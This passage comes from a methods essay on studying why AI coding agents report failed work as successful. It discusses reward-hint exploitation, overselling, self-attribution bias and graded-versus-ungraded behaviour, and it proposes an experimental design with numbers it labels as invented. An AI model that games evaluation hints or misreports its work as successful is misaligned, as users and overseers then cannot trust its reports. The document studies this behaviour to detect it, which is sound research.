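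*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend. As training went on, a model increasingly exploited a hint about its evaluation when the label was "score" or "grade," but not when it was "cost" or "loss." A model that followed any conspicuous hint would have done so under either kind of label. The late training version also exploited the hints more often than the released o3 did, so released models may not behave like the versions Højmark and colleagues tested.

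### Habit or strategy?

A model can learn a behavior because the behavior was rewarded, without later adjusting it to get more reward. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026) calls such a fixed behavior a reflex and one that adapts to get more reward reward-pursuit. To distinguish them, nostalgebraist proposes checking whether the behavior responds to new evidence. Greenblatt's models kept overselling even though he plainly disliked it, so nostalgebraist considers their overselling a reflex, like the verbal tics that models keep using after users ask them to stop.

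A co-author of the contrastive study objected in the comments that models have been shown to adapt to what they believe the grader wants. nostalgebraist accepted that result but argued that models behave differently when a task looks graded than when they help an ordinary user. Both could be right, since the experiment used test-like coding tasks and Greenblatt's complaints came from real projects.

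A model that keeps overselling its work after the user complains may be doing so by reflex, but it may also be trying to satisfy an imagined grader, since the model learns nothing about the grader from the complaint. A better test would change what the model has learned about the grader and then examine its reports on ordinary work. If the overselling is a reflex, it would continue after that change. It could still be a success-signaling bias, but it would not be motivated in the sense used here.

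### The same failure as its own work and as another agent's

Researchers can also ask two copies of a model to judge the same failed episode. One copy continues the conversation in which it did the work and says whether the task succeeded. The other gets the log in a new conversation, presented as another agent's work.

| Shown as its own work | Shown as another agent's | What the result suggests |
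|---|---|---|
| Misses the failure | Spots it | Bias toward its own work |
| Misses the failure | Misses it | Inability, or a log that hides the failure |
| Spots the failure | Spots it | The model can recognize the failure, so any false report it originally gave had another cause, such as a stock phrase |
| Spots the failure | Misses it | Greater caution about its own work, or information that the other copy lacked |

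In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with ten models. In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness. When it rated its patches in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings rose most for faulty patches.

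Just telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings, which typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across authorship labels. The bias depended on the patch appearing as the model's own earlier reply, and was strongest when the model had really written it. An experimenter who only added "You wrote this" to a log could therefore miss the bias. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

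Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people become committed to their past choices, and they don't think it requires a model to scheme. A difference between the two conditions is therefore evidence of bias toward the model's own work, but not of a motive. Their tasks were simple and their models are now fairly old, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a current agent does a long job.

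The comparison needs failures that a fresh reader can recognize. The reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested could hardly identify faulty patches even in a new conversation, so presenting the same patches as the reviewers' own work would have revealed little. Kaddour and colleagues also compared models' ratings of their own patches with their ratings of other models' patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own 23 points higher, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches also worked most often, so both models may have preferred the better patches rather than favoring or disfavoring their own. To rule this out, both copies have to judge the same work.

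Several other things could produce a difference:

- **Stricter review.** A request to assess someone else's work may suggest that something is wrong with it. If the model also finds more imaginary faults in successful work, it has become stricter rather than more accurate.
- **Unequal information.** The original conversation may contain plans and reasoning that the log omits. Both copies should see the same material.
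- **Position in the conversation.** A model may treat its own earlier messages as more reliable than text from a user, whoever wrote them.
- **Recognition of its own style.** A model that recognizes its own writing in the supposedly foreign log may go easy on it there too, which would make the difference look too small.

Testing the model on another agent's failures as well helps separate the effect of presentation from the effect of having done the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 30 percent of its own failures successful when they are presented as its own work and 10 percent when they are presented as another's. For another agent's failures, the figures are 18 and 10 percent. Presentation alone then accounts for 8 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 12 depend on the model having done the work itself.

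### A worked study of one agent

No single comparison can separate all five explanations, but a study of one coding agent could combine several:

1. Give the agent 1,500 ordinary tasks and check the results with a program.
2. Add 100 impossible tasks whose logs contain a plain error message, and 100 solvable twins.
3. Draw 100 failures and 100 successes at random from the ordinary tasks and remove the closing messages. Ask separate copies for a new report with no notice, an irrelevant notice, a request for accuracy, or a notice that someone will check every claim.
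4. Show the same 200 episodes to fresh copies as another agent's work.
5. Have people check a sample of the outcomes and reports by hand, without knowing which condition each came from.

Here are two possible sets of results. All the numbers are invented.

| Share reported as successful | Agent fails to notice | Agent responds to consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks it completed | 97% | 97% |
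| Ordinary tasks it failed | 20% | 20% |
| Solvable twins | 98% | 98% |
| Impossible tasks | 2% | 24% |
| Frozen failures, no notice | 20% | 20% |
| Frozen failures, irrelevant notice | 21% | 20% |
| Frozen failures, request for accuracy | 19% | 15% |
| Frozen failures, notice of checking | 18% | 6% |
| Frozen failures, shown as another agent's | 19% | 5% |

Suppose that the frozen successes stay between 95 and 98 percent in every condition, so none of the changes comes from general caution.

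Results on the ordinary tasks can't separate the two patterns. With 450 failures in 1,500 tasks, the agent's criterion is about −0.5 in both patterns. That is below the accuracy-maximizing value of −0.3, so the usual test would show a success-signaling bias either way.

If the agent doesn't notice some failures, it will still admit nearly all of those that come with an error message. Telling it that its report will be checked will hardly make it more likely to report the others, and neither will presenting the work as another agent's. In that case, the model probably can't recognize these failures from the log, and people could read the log to find out why. If the log contains no sign of failure, the agent needs better tests or more informative tools, but if people can see the failure there, the model has misread the evidence.

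In the other pattern, the model recognizes 95 percent of the failures when they appear to be someone else's, so inability can't explain most of its false reports. Telling the model that its report will be checked also reduces false reports much more than asking it to be accurate does. These results are evidence of a motivated claim, although the model may also have reread the log more carefully when told about the check. They don't show that training rewards caused the behavior, which would take an experiment like the one by Højmark and colleagues.

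If false reports became rare when the work appeared to be another agent's, but the notices made no difference, the false reports would more likely come from a stock phrase or the model's commitment to its earlier work than from a response to consequences.

The hand-checked sample can change the false success rate. The ordinary tasks contain 90 false successes, 360 honest failures, 1,020 true successes and 30 false failures. Suppose people find that the program wrongly failed 5 of 50 apparent false successes and wrongly passed 4 of 200 apparent true successes. Scaled to the full groups, correcting these errors removes 9 false successes and adds about 20. If the labels in the other two groups are correct, the false success rate rises from 20 to 22 percent. Wrong passes are proportionally rarer but come from a much larger group, so most of the checking should go to apparent true successes.

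### How many failures the study needs

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a false success rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent in two independent groups, such as two agents working on different tasks. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

These are counts of verified failures, not tasks. An agent that fails 30 percent of its tasks would need to run about 1,400 tasks to produce that many failures, and one that fails 5 percent would need about 8,600. The 450 failures in the worked study are just enough to compare its agent with another. Failures from repeated runs of the same task add less information than failures from different tasks.

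Frozen episodes allow smaller samples because each failure appears in both conditions. Suppose a notice turns 6 percent of reports from false to honest and 1 percent from honest to false, lowering the rate of false reports from 10 to 5 percent. About 220 failed episodes would be enough to detect this drop. The 100 in the worked study would be too few, but they are enough to detect that study's fall from 20 to 6 percent. If 16 reports became honest and two became false, the 95 percent interval for the reduction would run from about 6 to 22 points.

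### What a published result should state

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the rates and to judge which explanations remain:

- the exact model version, instructions and tools, and whether the report format allowed an admission of failure or uncertainty
- the counts for all four combinations of report and outcome, along with the unclear reports and the rule for coding them
- how the researchers established each outcome, and how often hand checks disagreed among reported successes and among reported failures
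- what the tools told the agent before it reported, preferably with the full logs
- the number of separate tasks, the number of runs per task and an interval that allows for repetition
- the results for completed tasks and solvable twins alongside those for failures
- the exact wording of every notice, how the episodes appeared in the self-versus-other comparison, and any signs that the model recognized a test
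- the relative cost assigned to a false success and a false failure, if the study calls the agent biased
- which of the five explanations the study tested, and which could still account for the result
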